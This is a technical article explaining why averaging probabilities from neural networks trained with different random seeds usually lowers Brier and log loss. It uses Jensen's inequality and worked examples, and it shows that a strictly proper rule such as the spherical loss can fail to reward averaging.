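# Seed-averaged and single-seed forecasts under proper scoring rules

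## Training seeds, forecasts and scoring rules

Seed averaging means training the same model several times, changing only the random seed, and using the mean of the resulting probabilities as the forecast. It requires several training runs instead of one, but it usually lowers the forecast's penalty under standard scoring rules. A short mathematical argument about convex functions explains why. People often state this argument too broadly, attributing the improvement to a property of the scoring rule that does not guarantee it. The argument also leaves open how to interpret the probability from a model that has been trained only once.

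### What a training seed fixes

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training starts with random weights, runs the data through the network in small batches, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce a penalty on the network's predictions. Computers generate the random values with a deterministic formula that starts from a chosen number, the seed, so the same seed always yields the same values. A training seed fixes the random choices of a whole training run, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) also lists random changes to the training examples, such as flipping an image, and random operations inside the network. In language models, the seed can also affect how text is divided into training sequences. *PolyPythias*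 (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembles fifty training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. The training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so each seed produced sequences that no other seed had.

The seed does not fix quite everything. Some low-level software libraries run faster by allowing very slight differences in results from run to run. Summers and Dinneen could not control these differences with a seed, but they could switch them off, which reduced speed by about 15%.

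Differences of this size can change which model training produces. Summers and Dinneen trained an image classifier twice under identical conditions, except that in the second run they changed one weight by the smallest step that a 32-bit number allows. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by more than ten points after three. Both ended near 90% accuracy, but they were still different models. Over many repetitions, this one-bit change produced roughly as much variation as a new set of initial weights.

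Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated the same instability by removing all other randomness. They trained a network for a while, copied it, disturbed the copy, and then trained both on identical batches. Early in training, disturbing even a single weight sent the two networks to different solutions, but the effect faded quickly as training went on. Summers and Dinneen found that it faded more slowly, since randomness they introduced only after 50 of 500 passes still gave nearly the full variation. The results may not conflict, because Summers and Dinneen measured the spread in accuracy, while Kwok and colleagues tested whether two networks end in the same low-loss region.

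If any disturbance grows this way, it should matter little which random choice varies, and this is roughly true in practice. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that averaging language models that differed only in data order or only in initial weights gave most of the benefit of varying both. In image generators, each source of training randomness alone reproduced between 51% and 77% of the full spread between seeds (*The FID Lottery*, 2026), so the sources' effects overlap.

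Suppose two training runs on the same data give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95 that a certain bill passes by March. Both runs may have worked correctly, because many different settings of the weights can fit the training examples about equally well while disagreeing about a new case. Miller and Blume (2026) make this point about estimates of patients' risk in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*. The path of the optimisation, and therefore the seed, determines which of the many good solutions a flexible network reaches. Their logistic regression, fitted with a deterministic solver, showed no sensitivity to the seed. A gap of 0.35 is wide, though. For simulated cases with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, changing only the seed spread the middle 95% of a small network's estimates over a range 0.11 to 0.14 wide.

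### Sampling seeds and rewording

A language model's answers also vary because of random sampling after training. The trained model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random. When asked the same question twice, the same model may therefore write different reasoning and arrive at a different number. A sampling seed fixes these draws without changing the model's weights. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026), a paper on language generation, states that its error figures describe fresh sampling seeds at fixed trained checkpoints and do not estimate the uncertainty across training runs.

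Sampling noise is also worth averaging out. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in output on one set of creative tasks to sampling noise. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a forecasting system built on language models, reports a mean squared error of 0.1182 for one sampled forecast per question and 0.1140 for the mean of ten. However, resampling one model cannot replace a second training run. If the model that gave 0.95 gives 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97 when asked three times, more samples will estimate its average forecast more precisely, but they won't reveal that another seed would have produced 0.6.

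In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast news events, using one of several scoring rules as the reward, and drew five answers per question from each trained model. In the main comparison, with one training seed per reward, the model trained on the Brier rule had a slightly lower Brier loss than the model trained on the log rule. When they repeated those two conditions with three training seeds each, the models trained on the log rule had the lower average Brier loss. The five answers per question in the main comparison could not have revealed this reversal, because they all came from a single training run for each reward.

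Even minor rewording of the prompt can also change the number a model gives, as *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) notes. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), switching between gains and losses to describe the same odds changed models' advice more than repeated generations from one prompt did. The argument for seed averaging concerns variation between training runs, with the wording held fixed.

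### Scoring a probability

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of an event. For a yes-or-no event, it can be written as a single number *p*, the probability of "yes". The probability a model assigns is its credence, which becomes a forecast when the model reports it. Counting right and wrong answers is too coarse a test for these forecasts. As *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out, forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 make the same binary prediction, though they express very different confidence.

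A scoring rule takes the forecast and the outcome and returns a number. Conventions differ on its sign. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a standard reference, count higher scores as better, whereas most recent work treats the score as a penalty, or loss, so that lower is better. With *y* = 1 if the event happens and *y* = 0 if it does not, the two most common losses are:

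- Brier loss: (*p* − *y*)²
- Log loss: −ln *p* if *y* = 1, and −ln(1 − *p*) if *y* = 0

For the two forecasts about the bill they come out as follows.

| Forecast | Brier, bill passes | Brier, bill fails | Log, bill passes | Log, bill fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The Brier loss is at most 1, but the log loss is infinite when a forecast gives probability 0 to something that then happens. Turtel and colleagues kept all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 in training, which capped the log loss at about 6.9.

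According to Waghmare and Ziegel's review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), in 1950 Brier became the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and in 1956 John McCarthy first stated the general requirement clearly. Suppose that a forecaster believes the event has probability *q* and reports *p*. Under that belief, the expected loss is *q* times the loss if the event happens plus (1 − *q*) times the loss if it does not. A rule is proper if, for every *q*, no report has a lower expected loss than *p* = *q*. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher one.

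Take a forecaster who believes 0.7. The expected Brier loss of reporting *p* is

0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*² = *p*² − 1.4*p* + 0.7 = (*p* − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The square is zero at *p* = 0.7 and positive everywhere else, so the expected loss is lowest, at 0.21, when the forecaster reports the true belief of 0.7. It rises to 0.22 for a report of 0.6 and to 0.2725 for 0.95. The same steps with *q* in place of 0.7 give (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), so the Brier loss is strictly proper. The log loss is also strictly proper. For a belief of 0.7, the slope of its expected value is −0.7/*p* + 0.3/(1 − *p*), which is negative below 0.7, zero at 0.7 and positive above it.

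Many reasonable-looking rules are not strictly proper. Under the absolute difference |*p* − *y*|, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 − 0.4*p*, and so does best by reporting 1. Plain accuracy, which assigns a loss of 1 to a forecast on the wrong side of 0.5 and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. Every report above 0.5 gives this forecaster the same expected loss of 0.3, so reporting 0.7 is no better than reporting 0.6 or 1.

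### Convexity and calibration

Propriety concerns one forecaster's choice of what to report. How the mean of two forecasts will fare depends on something else, the shape of the loss curve. Draw the loss as a curve over the forecasts from 0 to 1, with the outcome fixed. Pick two points on the curve and join them with a straight line, the chord. The function is convex if, for every such pair, the curve between the two points never rises above the chord. In symbols, for any forecasts *a* and *b* and any weight *t* between 0 and 1,

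*f*(*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*) ≤ *t f*(*a*) + (1 − *t*) *f*(*b*).

Suppose the bill passes. The Brier losses at 0.6 and 0.95 are 0.16 and 0.0025, and the chord's midpoint lies at their mean, 0.081. This is the mean single-seed loss, which is what the loss of "the typical single model" means here. The seed average is 0.775, and its loss is 0.051, which lies below the chord. A loss is convex if the chord never lies below the curve, whatever the outcome. The Brier and log losses are both convex. The absolute difference is also convex, because its curve is a straight line, but it isn't proper, because it rewards dishonest reports. A rule can also be proper without being convex.

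Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match the observed frequencies, regardless of the rule used to score them. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 on 200 days, the forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 140 of those days and overconfident if it rains on 100. Calibrated forecasts can still have a higher loss than miscalibrated ones, so *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of combining language models' forecasts, measures calibration and loss separately. Of the 965 questions on which Turtel and colleagues tested their models, 28.5% resolved to "yes". A forecaster who gave 0.285 to every question would have been perfectly calibrated but uninformative, with a Brier loss of 0.204. The language model before its forecasting training had a lower loss, 0.186, although its probabilities missed the observed frequencies by about 11 percentage points on average.

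### Independent seeds and deep ensembles

Models are independently seeded when the experimenter draws their seeds independently, so that one run's random choices carry no information about another's. The models' errors need not be independent, because all the models learned from the same data, with the same architecture and objective. If the data contain nothing about late changes to the voting rules, for example, that gap weakens every seed's forecast for the bill.

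In principle, the difference between seed-averaged and single-seed forecasts is large. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) gives the textbook bound, in which the error of a majority vote shrinks towards zero as more classifiers join, provided they beat chance and err independently. The paper calls that setting idealised and unrealistic, and models that differ only in their seed are close to the worst case for it. When *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared pairs of image models, those that differed only in their initialisation shared the most errors, and the overlap shrank as the training methods became more different. Averaging over seeds can remove the part of the error that varies with the seed, but not the part the models share.

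In deep learning, averaging forecasts over training seeds goes back largely to *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). Researchers had long combined neural networks to get more accurate classifications. Lakshminarayanan and his colleagues at DeepMind wanted better probabilities, and they proposed the method as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over weights and are harder to build and slower to train. They trained several networks, five by default, under a proper scoring rule, each with different random initial weights and data shuffling, and then took an equally weighted average of the predicted probabilities. An optional step added slightly altered inputs to the training.

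They considered bagging, the older way of making ensemble members differ, in which each member trains on a random resample of the data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and in their experiments bagging made the results worse. They therefore trained every network on the full dataset and varied only the seed. Later work does not always use the plain mean. Kim and colleagues, for instance, average log probabilities.

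This setup raises two questions. The first is which scoring rules guarantee that the seed average's loss is no higher than the mean single-seed loss, and how much lower it is in practice. The second is whether to adjust a single model's forecast of 0.95 if it is one draw from the spread of credences that different seeds would have produced, and no other seeds are available.

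## The convexity argument and what it guarantees

Suppose that *K* seeds answer the same yes-or-no question, that seed *k* gives the probability *p*ₖ, and that *p̄* is the average of these probabilities. The convexity argument compares the loss of *p̄* with the mean single-seed loss. It starts by fixing the outcome. The event either happens or it doesn't, and in either case the loss becomes a function *L* of the forecast alone. *L* has to be convex, as the Brier and log losses are. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about convex functions, then gives

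*L*(*p̄*) ≤ the mean of *L*(*p*ₖ) over the *K* seeds.

The proof takes a few lines. At any point between 0 and 1, a convex curve has a straight line that touches it there and never rises above it. Let *s* be the slope of such a line at *p̄*. Every seed's loss lies on or above the line, so

*L*(*p*ₖ) ≥ *L*(*p̄*) + *s*(*p*ₖ − *p̄*).

Averaging both sides over the seeds removes the term with *s*, because *p̄* is the mean of the *p*ₖ and the differences *p*ₖ − *p̄* therefore average to zero. This leaves Jensen's inequality. If *p̄* is exactly 0 or 1, all the seeds give the same forecast, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

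Take three seeds that give an event probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95, so that their average is 0.75.

| Loss and outcome | Seed at 0.6 | Seed at 0.7 | Seed at 0.95 | Mean single-seed loss | Loss of 0.75 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, event happens | 0.1600 | 0.0900 | 0.0025 | 0.0842 | 0.0625 | 0.0217 |
| Brier, event fails | 0.3600 | 0.4900 | 0.9025 | 0.5842 | 0.5625 | 0.0217 |
| Log, event happens | 0.511 | 0.357 | 0.051 | 0.306 | 0.288 | 0.019 |
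| Log, event fails | 0.916 | 1.204 | 2.996 | 1.705 | 1.386 | 0.319 |

The average has the lower loss in every row. The gap in the last column is the seed spread, the amount that averaging gains.

If the inequality holds on each question, it also holds for the mean over all the questions in a test set. Rougier, in *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error*, proves it in this form for climate simulators, with points on a map in place of questions. The inequality also applies to a question that is still open. Because it holds under either outcome, the averaged forecast's expected loss is no higher than that of a seed picked at random, whatever the true probability of the event.

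In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) trace the link between averaging and convexity to Stone's 1961 work on decision theory and cite several restatements from the 1990s. The argument requires a concave score instead when higher scores are better, as in Steinhardt and Jagadeesan's university course notes, *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*.

### What the argument does not assume

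The proof does not depend on where the forecasts came from, so it holds even if the seeds share most of their errors, as models trained on the same data do, and even if they are all poor. The climate scientist James Annan gives an example in the blog post *why multi model mean is so good* (2010). Two models predict two quantities whose true values are both 0. One model predicts 1 and 3, and the other predicts 3 and 1, so each has a total squared error of 10. Their average predicts 2 and 2, which has a total squared error of only 8, even though both models are too high on both quantities and no errors cancel. Annan adds that the mean of several models of the Earth's climate is also a better estimate of the climate of Mars than the individual models are.

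Jensen's inequality applies whether forecasts vary because of training or sampling. *AIA Forecaster* and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) both use it to justify averaging repeated runs of one forecasting system, where the runs differ through sampling. Because the inequality applies to both kinds of variation, it can't show which is larger or which is more worth the compute needed to average it out.

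Some projects report a square root of the mean Brier loss. The index in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, for example, is 100 times one minus that square root. The guarantee survives the square root, so the root-mean-square error of the average forecast is never more than the mean of the members' own root-mean-square errors. Rougier expects this result but says that it "is not a mathematical certainty"; the triangle inequality proves it. A seed's forecasts on *N* questions form a point in *N*-dimensional space, and the outcomes form another. The root-mean-square error is the distance between the two points divided by √*N*. The triangle inequality implies that the distance from the average of several points to a target is never more than the average of their distances to it.

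### The Brier identity

For the Brier loss, the gap has an exact value. With *y* again standing for the outcome, split each seed's error into two parts:

*p*ₖ − *y* = (*p*ₖ − *p̄*) + (*p̄* − *y*).

Squaring both sides gives

(*p*ₖ − *y*)² = (*p*ₖ − *p̄*)² + 2(*p*ₖ − *p̄*)(*p̄* − *y*) + (*p̄* − *y*)².

Then average over the seeds. In the middle term, *p̄* − *y* is the same for every seed and *p*ₖ − *p̄* averages to zero, so the whole term vanishes. This leaves

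mean of (*p*ₖ − *y*)² = (*p̄* − *y*)² + mean of (*p*ₖ − *p̄*)².

The mean single-seed loss equals the loss of the average forecast plus the variance of the forecasts. In the example, the three forecasts are 0.15 below, 0.05 below and 0.20 above their average. The squares of these differences are 0.0225, 0.0025 and 0.04, and their mean is the variance, 0.0217, as in the table.

Because the variance does not involve *y*, the Brier gap is the same whether or not the event happens, and anyone with the three forecasts can calculate it before the outcome is known. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on deep ensembles for El Niño forecasts, does the same algebra for events with more than two possible outcomes and adds up the variances over the outcomes. It uses the term Jensen gap for the seed spread.

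*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) credits the identity to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby, who called the variance term the ambiguity. Other fields have had to rediscover it. Annan found it "mind-boggling" that other climate scientists seemed not to know it, and a reader pointed him to a standard neural networks textbook.

Wood and colleagues also warn that people often wrongly cite the identity as the reason all ensembles work. It applies to squared loss combined with the arithmetic mean. If the median replaces the mean, the guarantee no longer holds, even under squared loss. In the example, the median forecast is 0.7. If the event happens, that forecast's Brier loss is 0.09, higher than the mean single-seed loss of 0.0842. Jensen's inequality doesn't cover the log-odds average either, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic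 Beliefs* acknowledges.

Making the seeds disagree more can increase the gain in the identity without improving the averaged forecast. If the three seeds are replaced with others at 0.35, 0.95 and 0.95, the average is still 0.75 and its loss if the event happens is still 0.0625, but the variance rises from 0.0217 to 0.08. The gain is larger only because the new seeds are worse, with a mean loss that has risen to 0.1425. Wood and colleagues argue on similar grounds that ensemble builders should not try to maximise diversity, because it trades off against how good the members are.

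### Why the log-loss gap depends on the outcome

Under log loss, the gap in the example is 0.019 if the event happens and 0.319 if it fails, about seventeen times as large. The formula for the gap shows why. If the event happens, the mean single-seed loss is the mean of −ln *p*ₖ, which equals minus the logarithm of the seeds' geometric mean, the cube root of the product when there are three seeds. The gap is therefore

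ln(arithmetic mean ÷ geometric mean)

of the probabilities that the seeds gave to what happened. The probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95 have an arithmetic mean of 0.75 and a geometric mean of 0.736, which are close. If the event fails, the relevant probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.05. Their arithmetic mean is 0.25 and their geometric mean only 0.182.

Log loss depends on ratios between probabilities, and 0.05 is a sixth of 0.3, whereas 0.95 is less than twice 0.6. The 0.95 seed alone accounts for 59% of the three seeds' total log loss when the event fails. Averaging helps most under this rule when one seed gives the actual outcome a very low probability and the others do not. If a seed gives the outcome probability 0, its loss is infinite and so is the mean single-seed loss, but the averaged forecast's loss stays finite as long as any other seed gave the outcome a nonzero probability.

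When the forecasts differ only slightly, the log-loss gap is approximately their variance divided by twice the square of the average probability given to the actual outcome. For an arithmetic mean, the Brier-loss gap can therefore be calculated from a single measure of disagreement without knowing the outcome, but the log-loss gap also depends on which outcome occurs.

### The word "typical"

The common summary that the average beats the typical single model is correct if it refers to the mean single-seed loss, but it can be false on other readings. If the event in the example does not happen, two of the three seeds beat the average: the seeds at 0.6 and 0.7 have Brier losses of 0.36 and 0.49, while the average has a loss of 0.5625. The mean single-seed loss is higher, at 0.5842, only because of the 0.95 seed's large loss. If the event happens, only the 0.95 seed beats the average. The same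 seeds beat the average under log loss, since both losses grow as a forecast moves away from the outcome.

On a single yes-or-no question, the average forecast can't score better than the best seed or worse than the worst. It lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so one of them is at least as close to the outcome and the other is at least as far from it.

"Typical" can also mean the median seed. When the event fails, the median loss is 0.49, again lower than the averaged forecast's loss. Rougier points out that this pattern is common. Squared errors usually have a long upper tail, so their median lies below their mean, and a loss that is no greater than the mean can still exceed the median.

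The averaged forecast beats a larger share of the seeds over many questions than on a single one. Suppose that two events both happen, and that one seed gave them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 while another gave them 0.9 and 0.6. The averaged forecast is 0.75 for both events. Each seed beats it on one event, but has a mean Brier loss of 0.085 over the two, compared with 0.0625 for the average.

In the course that Steinhardt and Jagadeesan taught, the mean of the students' forecasts outperformed 67.8% of the students on one question and 91.5% of them over five. *Ensemble averaging and the curse of dimensionality* (Christiansen, 2018) reports a similar effect in climate science, where the mean of many models often has a smaller error than most or all of them, and often 30% less than the median model. A simple case gives about the same reduction. If the models and the observations scatter around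 a common centre, each with variance *σ*², then a model's mean squared error is 2*σ*² and the centre's is *σ*². The mean of many models approximates the centre, so its root-mean-square error is about 0.71 times that of a single model.

Rougier works out when the average should beat every member. In his model, member *i* has a constant bias *μ*ᵢ and, at each point on the map, an independent random error with variance *σ*². Over many points, its mean squared error approaches *μ*ᵢ² + *σ*². For the average of *k* members, the limit is the square of the average bias plus *σ*²/*k*. The average beats every member if there are enough members and every bias is smaller than *σ* in absolute value. Rougier simulated 42 climate models and only 22 map regions, with 30 different sets of biases that met this condition. For every set, the average beat all 42 models with probability at least 0.94. When he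 raised every bias by *σ*, which made them all positive and most of them larger than *σ*, some models beat the average, but it still beat more than half of the 42.

Unlike the errors of Rougier's simulators, the seeds' errors on a question are far from independent. But if all the seeds share an extra error on each question, with variance *τ*² and unrelated to their individual errors, it adds *τ*² to the loss of every seed and to the loss of the average, so the ranking does not change. Seeds of one training recipe should also have similar overall biases. The average will therefore probably beat nearly every seed over a long test set. This expectation depends on a model of how the errors arise and could fail for a particular set of seeds, whereas Jensen's inequality holds for any set.

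The guarantee also assumes that the alternative to averaging is to pick a seed at random, with equal chances. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) study unequal chances, which arise, for instance, when someone chooses members by their past performance. Suppose a developer has some way of telling which seed is best, and picks the 0.95 seed with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the event happens, the expected Brier loss is 0.027, well below the plain average's 0.0625. A weighted average restores the guarantee. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the forecast is 0.89 and its loss is 0.0121. Davis-Stober and colleagues show that weights that restore the guarantee always exist, and conclude that combining forecasts is almost always preferable to choosing one member, unless the best member can be identified for certain.

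### How the loss falls with the number of seeds

So far the seeds have been a fixed set. Someone deciding how many to train needs to know the expected loss of their average forecast before training them. Suppose the question, the outcome and the training data are fixed, and only the seed varies. A seed's credence is then a random draw from a distribution with some mean *m* and variance *V*. The average of *K* independent draws also has mean *m*. Its variance is *V*/*K*, because the sum of the draws has variance *KV*, and dividing the sum by *K* divides its variance by *K*².

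The same split as before, this time around *m*, gives

(*p̄* − *y*)² = (*p̄* − *m*)² + 2(*p̄* − *m*)(*m* − *y*) + (*m* − *y*)².

The middle term is zero in expectation, so

expected Brier loss of *K* seeds = (*m* − *y*)² + *V*/*K*.

*To tune or not to tune the number of trees* (Probst and Boulesteix, 2017) derives this formula for random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. The first term, the part of the loss that the seeds share, stays constant however many seeds are averaged. Only the second term depends on drawing the seeds independently.

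The returns from adding seeds diminish quickly. Averaging two seeds removes half of *V*, averaging five removes 80% and averaging ten removes 90%. Going from *K* − 1 seeds to *K* lowers the expected loss by *V*/(*K*(*K* − 1)), which is *V*/2 for the second seed and *V*/90 for the tenth.

The variance within a set of *K* seeds has an expected value of *V*(1 − 1/*K*), which is less than *V* because the seeds scatter around their own average instead of *m*. A variance of 0.0217 among three seeds therefore suggests that *V* is about 0.0325, although three draws give only a rough estimate. If *V* is 0.0325, averaging three seeds reduces the expected loss by 0.0217 compared with using one, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it by another 0.0108. For a test set, the same formula applies with *V* averaged over the questions.

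Log loss has no equally simple formula. For large *K*, its expected value is also roughly a constant plus a term proportional to 1/*K*, and the size of that term depends on the outcome, for the reason already given.

### Does another seed always help?

The *V*/*K* formula implies that, for the Brier loss, each additional seed lowers the expected loss of the average if *V* is positive. Mattei and Garreau asked which other losses have this property and concluded that "ensembles are getting better all the time if, and only if," the loss is convex.

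The "if" half is a theorem, which they credit to Marshall and Proschan (1965). The proof applies Jensen's inequality to the averages left after dropping one member. In the example, dropping each of the three seeds in turn gives pairs with averages of 0.65, 0.775 and 0.825, and the mean of these is 0.75, the three-seed forecast. The loss of that forecast is therefore no higher than the mean loss of the pairs. If the event happens, the mean Brier loss is 0.0842 for one seed and 0.0679 for a pair, and the loss for all three is 0.0625.

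The convexity argument holds for any set of forecasts. The theorem that training one more seed helps in expectation also requires the members to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Independently drawn seeds satisfy this. Mattei and Garreau show how exchangeability can fail, using a third member that is a copy of the first. The average of two independent seeds has variance *V*/2. Adding the copy gives the first seed two thirds of the weight and raises the variance to 5*V*/9, so the larger ensemble has the higher expected Brier loss. The theorem also doesn't cover boosting, because boosting trains each model to correct the previous ones, so the order matters.

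The "only if" half means that if a continuous loss is not convex, averaging makes at least some ensembles worse. Under such a loss, there are two forecasts whose midpoint has a higher loss than the two have on average, so an ensemble of those two gets worse when it averages them. Other ensembles can still improve. For smooth losses, Mattei and Garreau prove that the long-run effect depends on how the loss curves at *m*, the forecast that the average approaches as members are added. Large ensembles keep improving as they grow if the loss curves upwards at *m*, and keep getting worse if it curves downwards. Some strictly proper rules curve downwards in places, so strict propriety is not enough for the theorem.

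Plain accuracy is the most common loss that isn't convex. Mattei and Garreau tested it with a small neural network that classified images of skin lesions as melanomas or benign growths. They trained the network on 1,548 images of 28 by 28 pixels and tested it on 443. The ensemble members came from this single trained network, not from separate seeds. Mattei and Garreau left dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, running during the test, so each new random pattern gave a new forecast. They averaged growing numbers of these forecasts and repeated the procedure 500 times.

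As the ensemble grew, the log loss fell steadily on the whole test set, both on the images that a very large ensemble would classify correctly and on those it would get wrong. Accuracy showed no clear trend overall, but it rose on the first group and fell on the second. For example, if the average forecast for a melanoma settles at 0.45, a single noisy forecast will sometimes land above 0.5 and count as correct. Averaging removes this noise, so a large ensemble consistently misclassifies the image, even as the log loss on it keeps falling. The experiment confirms the theory's predictions about averaging. It used dropout instead of training seeds, which doesn't weaken this result because dropout members are also exchangeable, but we can infer little about seeds from the sizes of the changes.

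Probst and Boulesteix had already shown how a whole test set can mislead in this way. In one of their examples, a single tree has probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.55 and 0.6 of getting six cases wrong. The expected error rate of a majority vote is 27.5% with one tree and falls to about 23% with seven, as the vote becomes nearly certain to get the four easy cases right. With more trees it climbs towards 33.3%, because the vote increasingly gets the two hard cases wrong. They also ran random forests on 306 public datasets and found that on most of them the error rate fell throughout, while on others it reached a minimum and rose again. They nevertheless advise using as many trees as the computing budget allows. A developer who stops adding trees when accuracy peaks keeps some correct answers that were due to luck, but gets worse probabilities than more trees would give.

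Crowds of people show the same divide between convex and non-convex losses. Mattei and Garreau reused data in which about 450 people had predicted the audience ratings, out of 100, of 20 films. For the three films they plotted, the squared error of the average guess fell as the crowd grew. Under two other losses, which are not convex because they level off for large errors, larger crowds did better on one film and worse on the other two, where the average guess settled more than ten points from the true rating.

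A guarantee about one loss does not extend to other measures of quality. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, trained several of these models from different random seeds and averaged their outputs at every step. This lowered the squared-error loss used in training, as convexity guarantees, but did not consistently improve a standard measure of how closely the generated images resemble real ones. In their opening example, the ensemble's images scored better than those of the average single model but worse than those of the best one.

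### "The Error of Crowds"

People have used the squared-error identity to argue for modesty: a group's average has a lower error than its members do on average, so each member should move towards the group. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this argument in "The Error of Crowds", a blog post of 1 April 2007, because the identity is a tautology. It holds for experts' estimates of the closing value of a stock index, but also for the experts' weights in pounds, treated as estimates of the price of oil in dollars. He argued that an equation that is true of meaningless numbers cannot be evidence about how opinions work.

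He added that the conclusion depends on the error function. Suppose students each estimate the answer to a maths problem and lose marks according to the square root of their error, and their professor tells them that they all missed in the same direction. Because the square root is concave, Jensen's inequality is reversed, and a student does better in expectation by adopting a random classmate's estimate than the class average. The students would still be wise to discuss the problem. *[SEQ RERUN] The Error of Crowds*, a later repost with a summary, concludes that sharing thoughts and arguing over differences "is not like taking averages".

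The professor's hint is unnecessary for probabilities of a yes-or-no event, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and so all the seeds' forecasts err in the same direction. With the square root of the error as the loss, averaging the three seeds' forecasts in the example increases the loss whether or not the event happens. The loss rises from a mean of 0.468 for the individual seeds to 0.500 for the average if the event happens, and from 0.862 to 0.866 if it doesn't.

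The economist Robin Hanson answered that modesty, properly understood, tells people to average their probability distributions rather than their point estimates. Under his proposal, each person then chooses the action with the best expected result under the combined distribution, whatever the error function is. The result of averaging point estimates also depends on the scale, since the square of the average length is not the average of the squared lengths. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's answer as a fair defence of modesty but not of the argument from the squared-error identity. He wrote that the natural loss for probabilities is the log score, for which that identity fails, although Jensen's inequality still applies. He thought the real issue was whether keeping one's own opinion is like being a random member of the group.

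Hanson's reply suits seed averaging well, because seed averaging already combines probabilities. The square-root loss is also a poor way to score them, because it rewards false certainty. A forecaster who believes 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.63 from reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 from reporting 1. Acting on an averaged distribution still does not restore the guarantee for every decision. Suppose three seeds give 0.4, 0.45 and 0.9, a user acts only if the probability is above 0.5, and the event does not happen. The average of all three, 0.58, leads the user to the wrong decision, although two of the seeds would have led to the right one.

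Yudkowsky is right that the inequality is a tautology, so a developer choosing between one random seed and the average of several can rely on it without showing that the seeds are independent, unbiased or accurate. But the inequality also holds for bad forecasts, so it does not show that the average is accurate. In the discussion under the post, a reader mentioned a class of 73 students who had guessed the number of beans in a jar, where the average guess came third. Yudkowsky replied that the surprise was how nearly the students' errors cancelled, and that Jensen's inequality does not explain this. There is less reason to expect errors to cancel among seeds trained on the same data. If *m* is 0.75 and the event does not happen, the average of even an unlimited number of seeds has a Brier loss of 0.5625, more than twice the 0.25 of a forecaster who always says 0.5.

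## Strictly proper rules under which averaging can hurt

Taking a plain average of the seeds' probabilities does not help under every strictly proper rule, though people often say that averaging seeds does. One of the standard strictly proper rules is a counterexample.

### The spherical loss

Think of a yes-or-no forecast as an arrow in the plane with coordinates (*p*, 1 − *p*). By Pythagoras, its length is √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). The spherical loss is

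1 − (probability given to what happened) ÷ (length of the arrow).

The formula has a simple geometric meaning, although Levinstein (2017) admits in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* that it looks odd. The outcome, like the forecast, is an arrow, (1, 0) if the event happens and (0, 1) if it doesn't. The loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two arrows.

The same geometry shows that the rule is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* has an expected loss of

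1 − [*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)] ÷ √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

The term in square brackets is the dot product of the belief arrow and the report arrow. Dividing it by the length of the report arrow leaves the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between them. The forecaster can't change the belief arrow, so the best report points in the same direction. Because the coordinates of each arrow add up to 1, that happens only when *p* = *q*.

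Now suppose that two seeds give an event probabilities of 0.02 and 0.20, so that their average is 0.11.

| Outcome | Seed at 0.02 | Seed at 0.20 | Mean single-seed loss | Loss of 0.11 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.9796 | 0.7575 | 0.8685 | 0.8773 | −0.0088 |
| Event fails | 0.0002 | 0.0299 | 0.0150 | 0.0076 | 0.0075 |

Averaging the two seeds raises the spherical loss by 0.0088 relative to their mean loss if the event happens, and lowers it by 0.0075 if it doesn't. If the true chance of the event is *π*, averaging therefore raises the expected spherical loss when 0.0088*π* > 0.0075(1 − *π*), or when *π* is above about 0.46. Under the Brier loss, averaging the same two seeds lowers the loss by 0.0081 whatever the outcome.

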